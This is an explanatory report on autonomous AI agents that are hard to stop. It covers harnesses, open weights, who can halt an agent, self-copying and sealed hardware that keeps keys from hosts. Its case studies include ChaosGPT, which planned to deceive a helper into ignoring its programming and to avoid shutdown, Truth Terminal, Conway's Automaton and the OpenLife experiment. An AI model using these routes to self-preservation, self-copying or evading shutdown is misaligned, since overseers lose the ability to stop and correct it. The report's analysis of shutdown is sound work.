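# Autonomous agents built on open-weight models that no one can stop

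## Agents, open weights and who can stop them

An autonomous AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, such as browsing the web, running commands, sending messages or spending money, without a person approving each one. Many agents rely on a model that runs on the servers of the company that trained it, and that company can cut them off. Others use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a machine of their choosing, so the company that trained the model cannot shut them off. During 2026, researchers and policy writers began to ask what happens when an agent keeps running and nobody can stop it, or nobody is around to do so. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, calls the extreme case a "sovereign agent" in a report covered by Euronews in *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch*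 (2026).

### Model, weights and harness

The models inside these agents are language models, which take in text and compute a continuation. A model's weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, which means they keep the weights private and sell access through an interface called an API. The customer's software sends text to the company's servers, identifies itself with a secret string called an API key, and gets text back. Meta's Llama 3.3 and many of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba are open-weight, which means their developers have published the weights. A developer can stop offering the weights or change the licence on the next version, but existing copies keep working, and the developer can't see how they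 are used.

A model alone does nothing between requests. To become an agent, it needs software that calls it in a loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) breaks this loop into steps: the software receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out the action the model proposes, observes the result and starts again. If the goal is to keep a website online, for example, the software sends the model the goal and the latest error log, the model returns a command, and the software runs it and sends back the output. This repeats until something ends the loop.

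The software around the model is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the record of past work is stored and when execution may stop. The stopping rule matters most here. It is a few lines of code that the operator, the person or group that starts the agent and sets its goal, can leave out.

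Whether a harness is open and whether its model is open are separate matters, though press coverage often conflates them. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Publishing the harness's full source code would still leave the model closed. Anyone can read, copy and alter the code of OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, but its users commonly connect it to a closed model, and the company behind that model can stop the agent by refusing its next request.

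### How one person sets up a long-running agent

TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent* (August 2026) explains how to install OpenClaw. The operator needs a Linux machine with 4 gigabytes of memory and 20 gigabytes of free disk space, such as a desktop computer, a rented virtual server or a home storage device. One command installs the harness, and the operator then chooses a model in a set-up wizard. The guide lists an API key from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic among the prerequisites. People who own a suitable graphics processor also have the option of running an open-weight model locally.

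The reason for that order is size, since the harness fits on almost any computer but the model does not. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights. Stored at half a byte each, a common form of compression, they take up about 35 gigabytes, and the computer has to hold nearly all of that in fast memory at once.

Once the model answers, the operator gives the agent tools. OpenClaw can run shell commands, browse the web, read and write files and connect to messaging apps. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness writes notes to disk and includes them in later calls. A timer lets the agent run without waiting for its owner to type. It can start every half hour, for example, read its notes and continue working. Ordinary server software already has features that suit continuous operation. For example, TechRadar's command for installing the optional chat window includes a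 setting that restarts that program after a crash unless someone has deliberately stopped it.

The agent also needs accounts and money. The operator gives it passwords or keys for email, social media or a cloud provider, and a card, prepaid balance or cryptocurrency wallet to pay with. The agent's runway is how long its reserves and income can cover its computing. At one dollar an hour, which the Chinese developer MiniMax has reported for its M2.5 model under certain configurations, 500 dollars covers about three weeks of continuous operation.

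### Who can halt it

Four kinds of party can stop such an agent. The operator can end the process. The model's developer or provider can refuse to answer the agent's calls. The host, who owns the machine running the agent or its model, can switch that machine off. The services that hold the agent's money and accounts can freeze or close them. Which of these parties can still stop the agent depends on where the model runs.

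| Who could stop the agent | Closed model through its developer's paid interface | Open-weight model on a rented server | Open-weight model on the operator's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer of the model | Yes, by revoking the key or closing the account | No | No |
| Host other than the operator | Yes, if the harness runs on a rented machine | Yes, by ending the rental | There is none |
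| Services holding money and accounts | Yes, by blocking payment for the model | Yes, by blocking payment of the rent | No, though they can limit what it reaches |

In the first column, the developer has real power, and a government can use it too. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the reaction abroad centred on Washington holding a "kill switch" over other countries' use of AI, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. A similar order would not disable a copy of Llama on someone's own disk.

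The table leaves out a common arrangement that falls between its first two columns, in which a third company runs an open-weight model and sells access by the request. That company can refuse a customer, but several companies can offer the same model, so the operator can change an address and a key and keep the agent running on identical weights. An agent that loses access to a closed model can only move to a different model, which may behave differently.

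Cutting off an agent's money is less effective than the last column suggests, and cryptocurrency complicates it in the other columns. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the funds, and no bank is involved. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that nobody can disable such a wallet at the protocol level. The funds in it can sometimes be frozen, however, because many payments use stablecoins, tokens whose issuer promises a fixed value. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) list freezes by stablecoin issuers among the ways to quarantine an agent that no one can shut down directly.

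Some builders also try to remove the operator's control. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) separates an agent's autonomy from its "non-overrideability", which comes from the infrastructure the agent runs on. A simple program can be non-overrideable with little autonomy. Builders usually rely on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor in which software can create and keep its own secret keys, so that even the person who launched it cannot extract them or sign in its place. The owner of the hardware cannot read or alter what is inside but can still cut the power, so Hu and Fangting go too far, for any single machine, when they conclude that none of the parties involved can stop such an agent. The agent outlasts a power cut only if another machine takes over, which depends more on copies and money than on cryptography.

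### Neglected, abandoned and unleashed agents

An agent can end up running without control in several ways, each with a different remedy. A neglected agent has an operator who could stop it but is not watching it. For example, someone starts an agent on a spare computer, a timer keeps triggering it, and weeks later the owner has forgotten which accounts it can use. Telling the owner is enough to get it stopped.

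An agent is abandoned when it loses its operator, which Hu and Fangting say can happen when the owner dies, loses the keys, or belongs to an online collective whose members drift away. Their paper is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, so it offers no evidence on how often this happens. If an agent runs on a blockchain and pays from a wallet, running out of money freezes it without deleting it, and anyone who sends funds to the wallet can restart it, even decades later. An ordinary agent that pays its server rent with its dead owner's credit card lasts only until the bank closes the card.

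An unleashed agent is one whose operator intends from the start not to control it. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball reports meeting people, some of them well funded, who say they plan to release swarms of self-sustaining agents as performance art or because they believe computation can never be unsafe. He names none of them, so his report is hard to check. Qu and colleagues add a commercial motive. Because platforms suspend accounts and change their rules, an agent that doesn't depend on any single platform protects its owner's income.

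Qu and colleagues describe three ways to arrange the wallets of an agent that copies itself, and the choice determines how much power the operator keeps to stop the copies. If all copies share one wallet with the operator, the operator can cut off their funds by emptying it. If each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns, the operator gives up both the profit and this control. In a middle version, each copy keeps a private wallet and pays the operator a share of its surplus, so the operator collects money but has little left to withhold. The researchers expect the arrangements that pay the operator to appear first.

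### Disobedient and unstoppable are different things

Ball's essay distinguishes rogue agents from self-sovereign ones, while public discussion tends to call any agent that alarms people "rogue". A rogue agent acts in ways that no human knew of or approved. A self-sovereign agent pays for its own computing, and its weights are not held in any single place where a person could shut it down. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were rogue but not self-sovereign, since their weights never left OpenAI's own computers and someone could have cut the power as a last resort. Agents could also be self-sovereign without being rogue, and Ball imagines lawful ones that belong to no one, support themselves by selling services and harm nobody.

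His second category is narrower than the class of agents that nobody will stop. For example, someone might run an open-weight model on a home computer, tell it to harass a politician, and have no intention of turning it off. This agent is not rogue, because it follows its instructions, and it is not sovereign, because it runs in one known place and its owner pays for the electricity. But the developer cannot reach it and there is no outside host, so stopping it depends on the owner.

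### Four properties of a self-sovereign agent

The most careful account of the extreme case is the paper by Qu and colleagues, who work at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, and who first circulated it in March 2026. They define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- Operational independence: it carries out tasks, including running programs and dealing with online services, without human oversight in real time.
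- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough money, computing credit or paid services to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself across different infrastructures, so that no one party can easily shut it down alone.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing as its surroundings change.

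Secondhand accounts describe the four properties differently. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, lists them as earning revenue, holding funds in a wallet whose keys the agent possesses, buying computing and replicating. That list splits resource autonomy into its parts and omits adaptation. This makes the standard look lower than it is, because an agent that meets all of ITWeb's conditions can still fail the first time a platform changes its rules. Ball describes operational independence as the ability to decide what it wants to do. Qu and colleagues claim less, since they consider only agents that have a top-level goal set by a person and never rewrite it. An agent could therefore have all four properties and still be doing what its absent creator asked.

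The authors arrange the properties in four levels and state what can still stop an agent at each. At the first, a sponsor supplies the accounts and computing, and ending the process or revoking a credential is enough. An agent reaches the second when its expected revenue covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is revenue over some period, and the costs are, in order, running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. The paper cites one user's account of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Running a model at $1 an hour would cost $168 over the same week. The two figures come from different systems, and the revenue figure comes from a LinkedIn post, so they show only that the two sides of the inequality can be similar in size. At this level, even a profitable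 agent stops when its host shuts down the one machine it runs on.

The third level removes that weakness through copying. In the paper's terms, persistence becomes practical when λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that new copies come online faster than hosts remove existing ones. If hosts delete a copy after ten days on average, each copy must start more than one successor in that time. Meeting the condition does not guarantee survival. Under the simplest assumption, that takedowns hit copies at random and independently, a lineage that starts from one copy dies out with probability λ_takedown/λ_spawn. A lineage that copies itself twice as fast as hosts delete it has an even chance of dying out if it starts with one copy, and about one chance in a thousand if it starts with ten.

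Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and open weights make it more likely to hold. If every copy calls the same closed model, a provider that recognises the pattern can refuse them all in an afternoon, however fast they are copying themselves. No single provider can do this to agents built on an open-weight model, because each copy can run the weights itself on a large enough machine or buy access from any company willing to sell it. Qu and colleagues treat model access as one cost among others and do not distinguish between open and closed models, though their third level is hard to reach if one provider can cut off every copy.

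The fourth level adds adaptation, meaning the agent changes tactics when platforms act against it. Qu and colleagues knew of no agent at that level when they wrote. They attributed this to errors that build up over long runs, the risk that an agent makes itself worse when it alters its own tools, and thin evidence that agents can support themselves for long. Ball thinks today's best systems may already have the necessary capabilities. Both can be right, since the capabilities may exist without anyone having combined them into a working agent. The nearest examples Qu and colleagues found were agents with their own wallets, most of which relied on a single source of income, typically the launch of a joke cryptocurrency.

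## ChaosGPT and Truth Terminal, agents released on purpose in 2023 and 2024

Two agents became famous in 2023 and 2024 because their makers deliberately released them in public. ChaosGPT had instructions to destroy humanity and ran on a closed model from OpenAI. Truth Terminal, which posted obscene jokes and mock prophecies, ran on an open-weight model from Meta and promoted a cryptocurrency that traders briefly valued at over a billion dollars. In each case a person made most of the important decisions and could still end the experiment, although much of the coverage presented both agents as acting alone.

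### Auto-GPT, the harness behind ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, an open-source harness that the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023. The user gives the agent a name, a role and a list of goals. The harness then repeatedly prompts the model for its next action, the reasoning behind it, a plan and a criticism of the plan. Actions include searching the web, saving files, running code and starting helper agents, which are separate conversations with a model that each handle part of the work.

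Auto-GPT normally waits for the user to approve its actions, but a setting called continuous mode removes that pause. AutoGPT's maintainers advise against the setting in their user guide because the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Pressing Ctrl+C ends the program, and another option caps the number of steps. The README for *Auto-GPT* by Significant Gravitas, a name taken from Richards's online alias, lists an OpenAI API key as a requirement and urges users to set spending limits on it because the program is expensive to run. If an operator does this, the agent stops when the allowance runs out, even if nobody is watching.

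### What ChaosGPT did

On 5 April 2023 an anonymous programmer posted a YouTube video of ChaosGPT at work. It drew over 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes. The operator had turned on continuous mode and given the agent the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" with five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality.

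Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) describes the run. ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and tweeted to attract followers interested in such weapons. It then started a helper agent running on GPT-3.5 to do more research, but the helper refused, saying it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then output a plan to deceive the helper and tell it to ignore its programming. That also failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google itself. When Vice wrote about the video, its Twitter account had posted two tweets and had 19 followers.

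A second video followed within about a week. In it, according to Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'*, the agent ranked its goals by what its resources allowed and chose manipulation. It planned to read and answer the comments on its tweets, research manipulation techniques and win people over. It replied to a few users in the style of a film villain, telling one that humanity was doomed. The account had about 2,600 followers by then. It had about 10,000 when Harrison Dupré looked at it for Futurism's *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, and the comments contained much more derision than praise.

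How the run ended is poorly documented. In *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one participant mentions that Twitter banned the account, and another asks how anyone could know that the agent was running at all. The same question applies to the press coverage. Harrison Dupré described the bot as still hard at work based on a new video and some tweets, but she presumed that the operator had posted the video, and a few short sessions could have produced all of this material.

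The operator's choices account for most of what alarmed people. The operator wrote the goals and the personality, turned on continuous mode and connected a Twitter account. The model supplied the search terms, the wording of the tweets and the attempt to persuade the helper. Between the videos, the agent moved from the first goal on the operator's list to the fourth, a change that headlines treated as a new tactic. Its output also included a note to avoid human authorities who might shut it down. This resembles a survival instinct, but the operator had asked for immortality, the harness prompts for self-criticism, and neither of Vice's reports describes the agent copying itself or taking any other step to survive. One forum participant suggested that the model was reproducing the many stories about cartoon and film villains in its training text. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter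 #2* judged that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons, and noted that agents of this kind planned badly over long tasks and repeated their mistakes.

### OpenAI could have cut off ChaosGPT

Accounts differ on which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* identified it as GPT-3.5, while Outlook Business and a participant in the forum thread named GPT-4. The confusion may come from the Auto-GPT harness, which used GPT-4 to generate text and GPT-3.5 to summarise files, and has a setting to use GPT-3.5 for everything.

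Whichever of the two models ChaosGPT used, OpenAI could have stopped it by cancelling one API key. Both models were closed, and the operator's video description named OpenAI's official API, so every step of the loop needed a response from OpenAI's servers. Neither Vice nor The Decoder reports that OpenAI cancelled the key. The operator, who was presumably also paying OpenAI's charges, could have pressed Ctrl+C or switched off the computer. Twitter could have closed the account, which would have cut off the agent's audience but left it running.

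Outlook Business also attributed Auto-GPT to OpenAI, which had made the models but not the harness. Revoking an operator's API key would not necessarily have stopped the agent, because the harness was open source and the operator could have altered it to call another model, including an open-weight one. In the spring of 2023, the agent would have been noticeably weaker after such a switch.

### How Andy Ayrey made Truth Terminal

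Truth Terminal came out of an experiment by Andy Ayrey, whom Burt Helm described in The Information as an artist and web designer living in rural New Zealand. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events posted on the forum LessWrong, Ayrey launched the website Infinite Backrooms in March 2024. On it, two copies of Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus talked to each other without a human taking part. He told them to let their imaginations run free, gave them Ctrl+C as a signal in case the conversation went too far, and promised to step in if it became dangerous, though he never did. The reconstruction states that he retrained Claude, but a reader corrected this, writing that he steered it with long prompts.

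Some of the conversations kept returning to a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene image long used to shock people online. Ayrey picked out the ones that interested him and, with help from another copy of Claude, wrote a paper on AI-generated religions. He then fine-tuned an open-weight model, continuing its training on the paper and about 500 of the strangest conversations.

The LessWrong reconstruction identifies the open-weight model as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, while ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* names the base version of Llama 3 at the same size. The dates favour ChainCatcher. Truth Terminal began posting on X, formerly Twitter, on 17 June 2024, and Meta did not release Llama 3.1 until 23 July, so the early posts cannot have come from that model, although Ayrey may have switched to it later. Both models are open-weight,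 so Meta had no way to disable his copy. Anthropic could have ended the Backrooms conversations by closing Ayrey's account, but that would not have affected a model he had already trained on them.

The choice of a base version also matters. A base model has not had the further training that turns a language model into a polite assistant, so it is much less likely to refuse the way ChaosGPT's helper did.

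A simple harness connected the tuned model to X (formerly Twitter). The model received text imitating a computer terminal and replied with commands, one of which published a post. The steady flow of posts was part of the design, since the terminal text included a reminder that the model sometimes got stuck on one thread of thought and should always return to Twitter.

On 8 July, three weeks after its first post, the account mentioned goatse for the first time, in reply to a user's question, and it kept returning to the subject. Ayrey had filled the training text with it, so it is unsurprising that the model raised it. The reconstruction misleadingly calls this an example of a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behaviour that some trigger releases.

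### Fifty thousand dollars and a token

In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began talking to the bot on X and asked what it would do with money. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, it requested its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further tuning, and $20,000 to $30,000 as a financial reserve. It also announced plans for a cryptocurrency token. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in bitcoin. He later described the payment on his podcast as a "no-strings attached" grant, according to BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025).

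The token that made the bot famous came from someone else. The LessWrong reconstruction gives the times:

- 10 October 2024, 10:11 p.m.: Truth Terminal posted about an invented species, Goatseus Maximus.
- 11:17 p.m.: a cryptocurrency enthusiast drew the bot's attention to a newly created token of nearly the same name, abbreviated to GOAT.
- 11 October, 1:16 a.m.: Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token and would buy some.
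- 1:28 a.m.: the bot replied that it did endorse it.

GOAT was a memecoin, a token based on a joke, with no use other than trading. The following week, Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reported that its market value was just under $300 million and that the bot's wallet held more than $500,000. The BBC reported that one of the tokens associated with the bot peaked above $1 billion and was worth about $80 million after prices settled. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. These market values were not money that Truth Terminal had, and holders could not all have sold at that price.

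### What Truth Terminal did without Ayrey

The Daily Dot traced the contents of Truth Terminal's wallet, then worth nearly half a million dollars, to donations from memecoin traders, and disputed the idea that the bot was getting rich on its own. GOAT holders had an obvious reason to send it some of their tokens, since a rich and visible mascot made GOAT more valuable. The headline of ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* gives a different impression. It credits the bot with turning $50,000 into millions, which suggests that it invested the grant well.

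Truth Terminal's words moved prices because it had a large and excitable audience, but nothing in the sequence of events required it to plan. A stranger created the token, Ayrey asked the question, and traders bought it. The model supplied the invented species and a favourable answer. On 21 October it briefly endorsed another token, which rose 30% within hours, but a celebrity's tweet can do the same. Blockworks called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice", and the reconstruction treats the episode as proof that an AI can manipulate markets. The timeline supports a weaker claim than either.

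Ayrey probably approved the endorsement as well. ChainCatcher's article on the grant reported that the model generated all the posts and that its developer reviewed them and released a selection. A note that X users attached to a post in October 2024, preserved by the Birdwatch Archive (2024), describes a "semi-autonomous" bot whose creator curates and publishes what it writes. The LessWrong reconstruction describes the bot as posting autonomously, but these two sources, from different months, describe human review. How much the review shaped the account depends on how many posts Ayrey rejected. If he published only one in ten, much of the humour was his. Either way, the account would have gone quiet if he had stopped approving posts.

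Ayrey also controlled the money. International Business Times reports that Andreessen asked for the bot's wallet address, but according to the LessWrong reconstruction, the money went to Ayrey's own wallet. The posting command it describes gave the model no way to move funds. Truth Terminal was a millionaire only in the sense that people associated Ayrey's wallet with it.

Ayrey could have ended the experiment at any time, and X could have closed the account. If Ayrey rented the machine that ran the model, its owner could have shut it down, but Ayrey could then have loaded the same weights elsewhere. Meta was the only party that could not intervene, which is the main practical difference from ChaosGPT.

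### Why people release agents deliberately

ChaosGPT's operator never gave a public name, so any account of the motive is a guess based on the videos, which look like provocation for an audience. Fortune (2022) reported an earlier case. In 2022, the machine learning expert Yannic Kilcher trained a bot on 134.5 million posts from an extremist board on the forum 4chan and had it post there. He then added nine more bots, which made 15,000 posts, and presented the result in a YouTube video titled "This is the worst A.I. ever." An operator who wants viewers has reason to keep the agent visible, which makes it easy for a platform to find and remove. Such an operator also has little reason to continue once people lose interest.

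Ayrey's motives seem closer to art and research. ChainCatcher attributes the project to his curiosity about simulated conversations between himself and AI. *Truth Terminal: AI Bot Wins $50K Bitcoin from Marc Andreessen* reports that he later founded Upward Spiral, an AI alignment research lab. Art of this kind creates pressure to give up control, because a performance about a machine that escapes its maker is less convincing if the maker approves every line. Andreessen had also publicly called for people to "FREE Truth Terminal". Ayrey kept the review in place, but another artist might see removing it as the purpose of the work.

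Blockworks quotes Truth Terminal's maker as "not a crypto person at all", and the traders' donations arrived only about four months after launch. The episode showed how an agent can attract money from people who neither built nor control it. If Truth Terminal's $500,000 had been cash and the model had cost $4 an hour to run, the wallet would have covered more than 14 years of computing. Strangers who hold a token tied to an agent also have a reason to keep that agent online after its maker loses interest. Other builders have since designed agents to earn enough to pay for themselves.

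Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that some people have told him they plan to release swarms of agents, either as performance art or because they believe computation is harmless. They go further than the operators of ChaosGPT and Truth Terminal because they want nobody to control the agents. Ball thinks society may one day treat such releases as crimes, "or at least grave sins". He also expects self-sovereign agents to appear even if nobody releases them on purpose, by escaping during training and testing or breaking out of ordinary commercial use.

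An agent's effects depend on what its harness connects it to. Running a model consists of multiplying and adding numbers, which hurts nobody by itself. A computer virus is also just computation, but it does damage because it runs on machines that control bank accounts and hospital records. The GPT models behind ChaosGPT could write a threat in an ordinary chat window, and only the user would see it. Once the operator gave the agent a Twitter account and removed the approval step, the same kind of text reached thousands of people.

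## Conway's Automaton and agents built to pay for themselves

Truth Terminal's money came from traders' gifts, and Andy Ayrey held the wallet. On 17 February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced Conway Research's *Automaton*, a harness meant to run without donors or a human treasurer. Its README describes it as the first AI that can "earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve" without a human. Wen published it with an essay on "Web 4.0", an internet whose main users are agents. The essay drew 5 million views, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), which summarises an interview he gave two days later. He took the name from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which simple rules produce elaborate patterns.

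As Christopher (2026) explains in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article for the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, agents already had wallets, a way to pay over the web, and timers that wake them on a schedule. Conway combined these around the rule that an agent must earn enough to keep running or stop.

### From first start to zero balance

An operator downloads the harness and starts it. The harness generates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to sign up for an API key. The operator enters a name, the creator's address and a "genesis prompt", the instruction that sets the agent's goal. The harness then runs the usual loop of model call, action and result. The agent can run commands, put a website online, register a domain name and send cryptocurrency. A separate timer program checks its balance even while the loop sleeps.

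Ordinary cloud companies ask new customers for a name, a login and a payment card, which an agent on its own does not have. Conway Research therefore runs Conway Cloud, a marketplace that rents Linux servers and sells access to models for stablecoins, with no account or identity check. Payments use x402, a recent standard named after the web's rarely used error code 402, "payment required". The server answers a request with a price, the agent's software signs a payment, and the server provides the service.

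The agent's balance determines how it runs. With enough money, it uses a leading model and wakes often. When the balance falls, the harness switches to a cheaper model, wakes the agent less often and drops non-essential tasks. If the balance falls to the next level, the agent makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any source of income. The loop stops when the balance reaches zero, but this need not be permanent because the creator can add funds with a command-line tool.

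A successful Automaton is also supposed to copy itself. It rents another server, sends money to a new wallet, writes the first instruction for the new agent and leaves it to run. This copies the harness but not the model, which stays on a provider's servers.

Every Automaton has a "constitution" of three ranked laws: do no harm, earn money only through honest work, and do not deceive. The first outranks the agent's own survival. The harness prevents the agent from editing these laws and passes them on to each child agent. But the code is open, so anyone who installs an Automaton can rewrite the laws before starting it for the first time.

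Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected within two days. He argued that agents like these lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI, and that Ethereum should supply guardrails. Nader Dabit, who is well known among cryptocurrency developers, replied that the field has always advanced through strange experiments. Christopher thought both had a point and wanted to see such agents tested in controlled settings.

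### Who could cut off an Automaton

The README lists four models that agents could buy through Conway: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5. The first three are closed, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each have refused the requests. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight.

Shortage of money pushes agents towards open-weight models. An agent called Fortune Cat ran on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours, according to Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post the agent itself produced. Its default model was the open-weight MiniMax M2.5, and the post puts the saving from replacing GPT-4 with smaller models at about 90%. An operator who chooses a cheap model to make the agent's money last longer may also remove the model developer's ability to stop the agent.

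The agents still depend on their host. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, describes an open-source body attached to a closed-source "vital system". Anyone can copy the harness, but Conway's service provides the servers, payments and model access. If Wen had turned that service off, every agent that depended on it would have stopped, whatever its balance.

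But agents can also buy from other sellers. *Welcome to February 13, 2026* (2026), from the newsletter The Innermost Loop, reports that an OpenClaw agent rented a server with bitcoin and then used its own wallet to buy model access for a second bot. The company that sold the access said this was the first documented case of an agent autonomously buying its credits. An agent that can do this doesn't depend on one marketplace, but it still needs money in its wallet, which any owner can provide.

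### What sealed hardware protects

The owner of an ordinary rented server can also read an Automaton's memory and disk, including the secret key to any wallet stored there, and take the money. Some builders avoid this by running the agent in a trusted execution environment, the sealed area of a processor described earlier.

Spore.fun, for example, launched in 2024 and runs on sealed servers from the company Phala. Qu and colleagues describe it as a shared environment where blockchain-based agents evolve, reproduce and compete.

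To seal the program, the processor encrypts the memory that the program uses, so the host sees only scrambled data and can't take the wallet key. The processor also computes a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider can check the signature and confirm that a particular program, with no hidden changes to the agent's instructions, controls the wallet.

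The host can still cut the power, and if the key existed only inside that machine, no one can ever move the money. Builders can avoid this by having other sealed machines hold the key and pass it to a replacement running the same code, but someone has to run and pay for those machines too.

Even if the harness is sealed, the developer of a closed model still receives every request. To seal the model too, the operator needs an open-weight model and a graphics processor with a sealed mode, which Nvidia introduced with its H100 chip. A determined host may still be able to break this protection. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secret keys from sealed Intel and AMD processors by attaching a device costing under $1,000 to the memory wiring.

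### What the agents earned

Wen seems, by his account, to have paid much of the bill in the first days. TBPN Digest reports that he loaded server credits $1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he reached the limit on his personal credit cards. Thousands of Automatons were checking for software updates by then, which indicates how many were running but not how much they earned.

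He was vague about which strategies made money. He said that agents that had found one had no more reason to advertise it than a human trader does. That is a fair reason for an agent that bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where anyone who knows a wallet's address can follow its bets. It is a weaker reason for an agent that sells software, because its creator could publish the agent's accounts without revealing much.

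Fortune Cat's post lists four "revenue models that actually work", starting with articles that earn tips. It reports no income, gives the agent's remaining balance as about $7.61 and ends with a wallet address for tips. The agent had started 371 worker agents, all of which had stopped, often because of network failures, timeouts or exhausted credit. These were short-lived helpers for parts of a task, so their number is not evidence of a growing population.

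Limited evidence from outside Conway points the same way. mycel's *agent economy report* (2026), which an agent wrote in late February, found signs of revenue for only two of more than 27 registered agents. One sold trading signals for 10 to 25 cents a request and made an estimated $10 to $50 a month. The other collected trading fees on a token, for an estimated $50 to $200. On a different platform, Build or Die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that had stopped, including one that had spent 60 cycles writing the date to a file and reading it back. Some stopped because their users ended them and others because their deposits ran out.

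Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, whose report on sovereign agents was covered by the Romanian outlet Digi24, cites Conway as an early sign of such agents. He notes that agents' abilities were limited at the time and have advanced considerably since.

The fullest record comes from a research project in Japan. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that had been running for about twelve weeks by mid-June 2026. The researchers built them on OpenClaw and removed the default settings that discourage an agent from trying to persist, including a clause against self-preservation. Each agent has a fixed budget, and the harness treats the agent as dead when the budget runs out. The researchers opened accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested, but assigned no daily tasks.

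The first agent, sami, had a budget of $30 a day, according to *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post by samiopenlife on the agent's blog. Over 79 days that comes to exactly $2,370, so the spending figure appears to be the full allowance rather than a metered bill. The agent earned the $50 in the second week, from one contract for a small bot, and earned nothing after that. One writing platform banned its account, another suspended it and a third limited its posting rate. Every bid it made on one marketplace for agents failed, and no jobs appeared on another.

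An agent's description of its own finances can be wrong, but the researchers' paper also reports blocked sources of income, login failures and a first income from outside. When they mapped sami's stored memories by topic, one cluster was labeled "Monetization Dead Ends". The agent kept running even though its earnings covered about 2% of its allowance, so almost all of its money must have come from someone else, most likely the researchers.

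### The arithmetic of survival

An agent's runway depends on three quantities. Call its reserve B, its running cost per hour c and its income per hour r. While c exceeds r, the reserve shrinks by c − r every hour, so

runway = B / (c − r) when c > r, and unlimited otherwise.

An agent can run its own model instead of paying a model provider for access. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family includes a model with 27 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, it fills 54 gigabytes, so it fits on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and leaves 26 gigabytes for the text it is working on. Rental prices for this chip differ widely between small marketplaces and large cloud companies. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, the agent needs $36 a day, or about $1,095 a month. With a $500 reserve, how long it can keep running depends on its income as follows.

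| Average income per hour | Loss per hour | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.50 | 14 days |
| $0.026, sami's average | $1.47 | 14 days |
| $0.75 | $0.75 | 28 days |
| $1.35 | $0.15 | 139 days |
| $1.50 or more | None | Unlimited |

Sami's rate of income would extend the runway by about six hours. Extra income extends it far more when the agent is close to breaking even. Raising income from $0.75 to $1.35 an hour makes the agent last five times as long. A cheaper machine has a similar effect. The agent needs $730 a month to break even on a machine that costs $1 an hour, and $2,190 on one that costs $3.

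The formula uses averages, but income is uneven. Sami's one payment came in the second week, and nothing followed for about nine weeks. An agent renting the A100 would need around $2,340 in reserve to get through a gap that long, even if its income covered its costs over the year.

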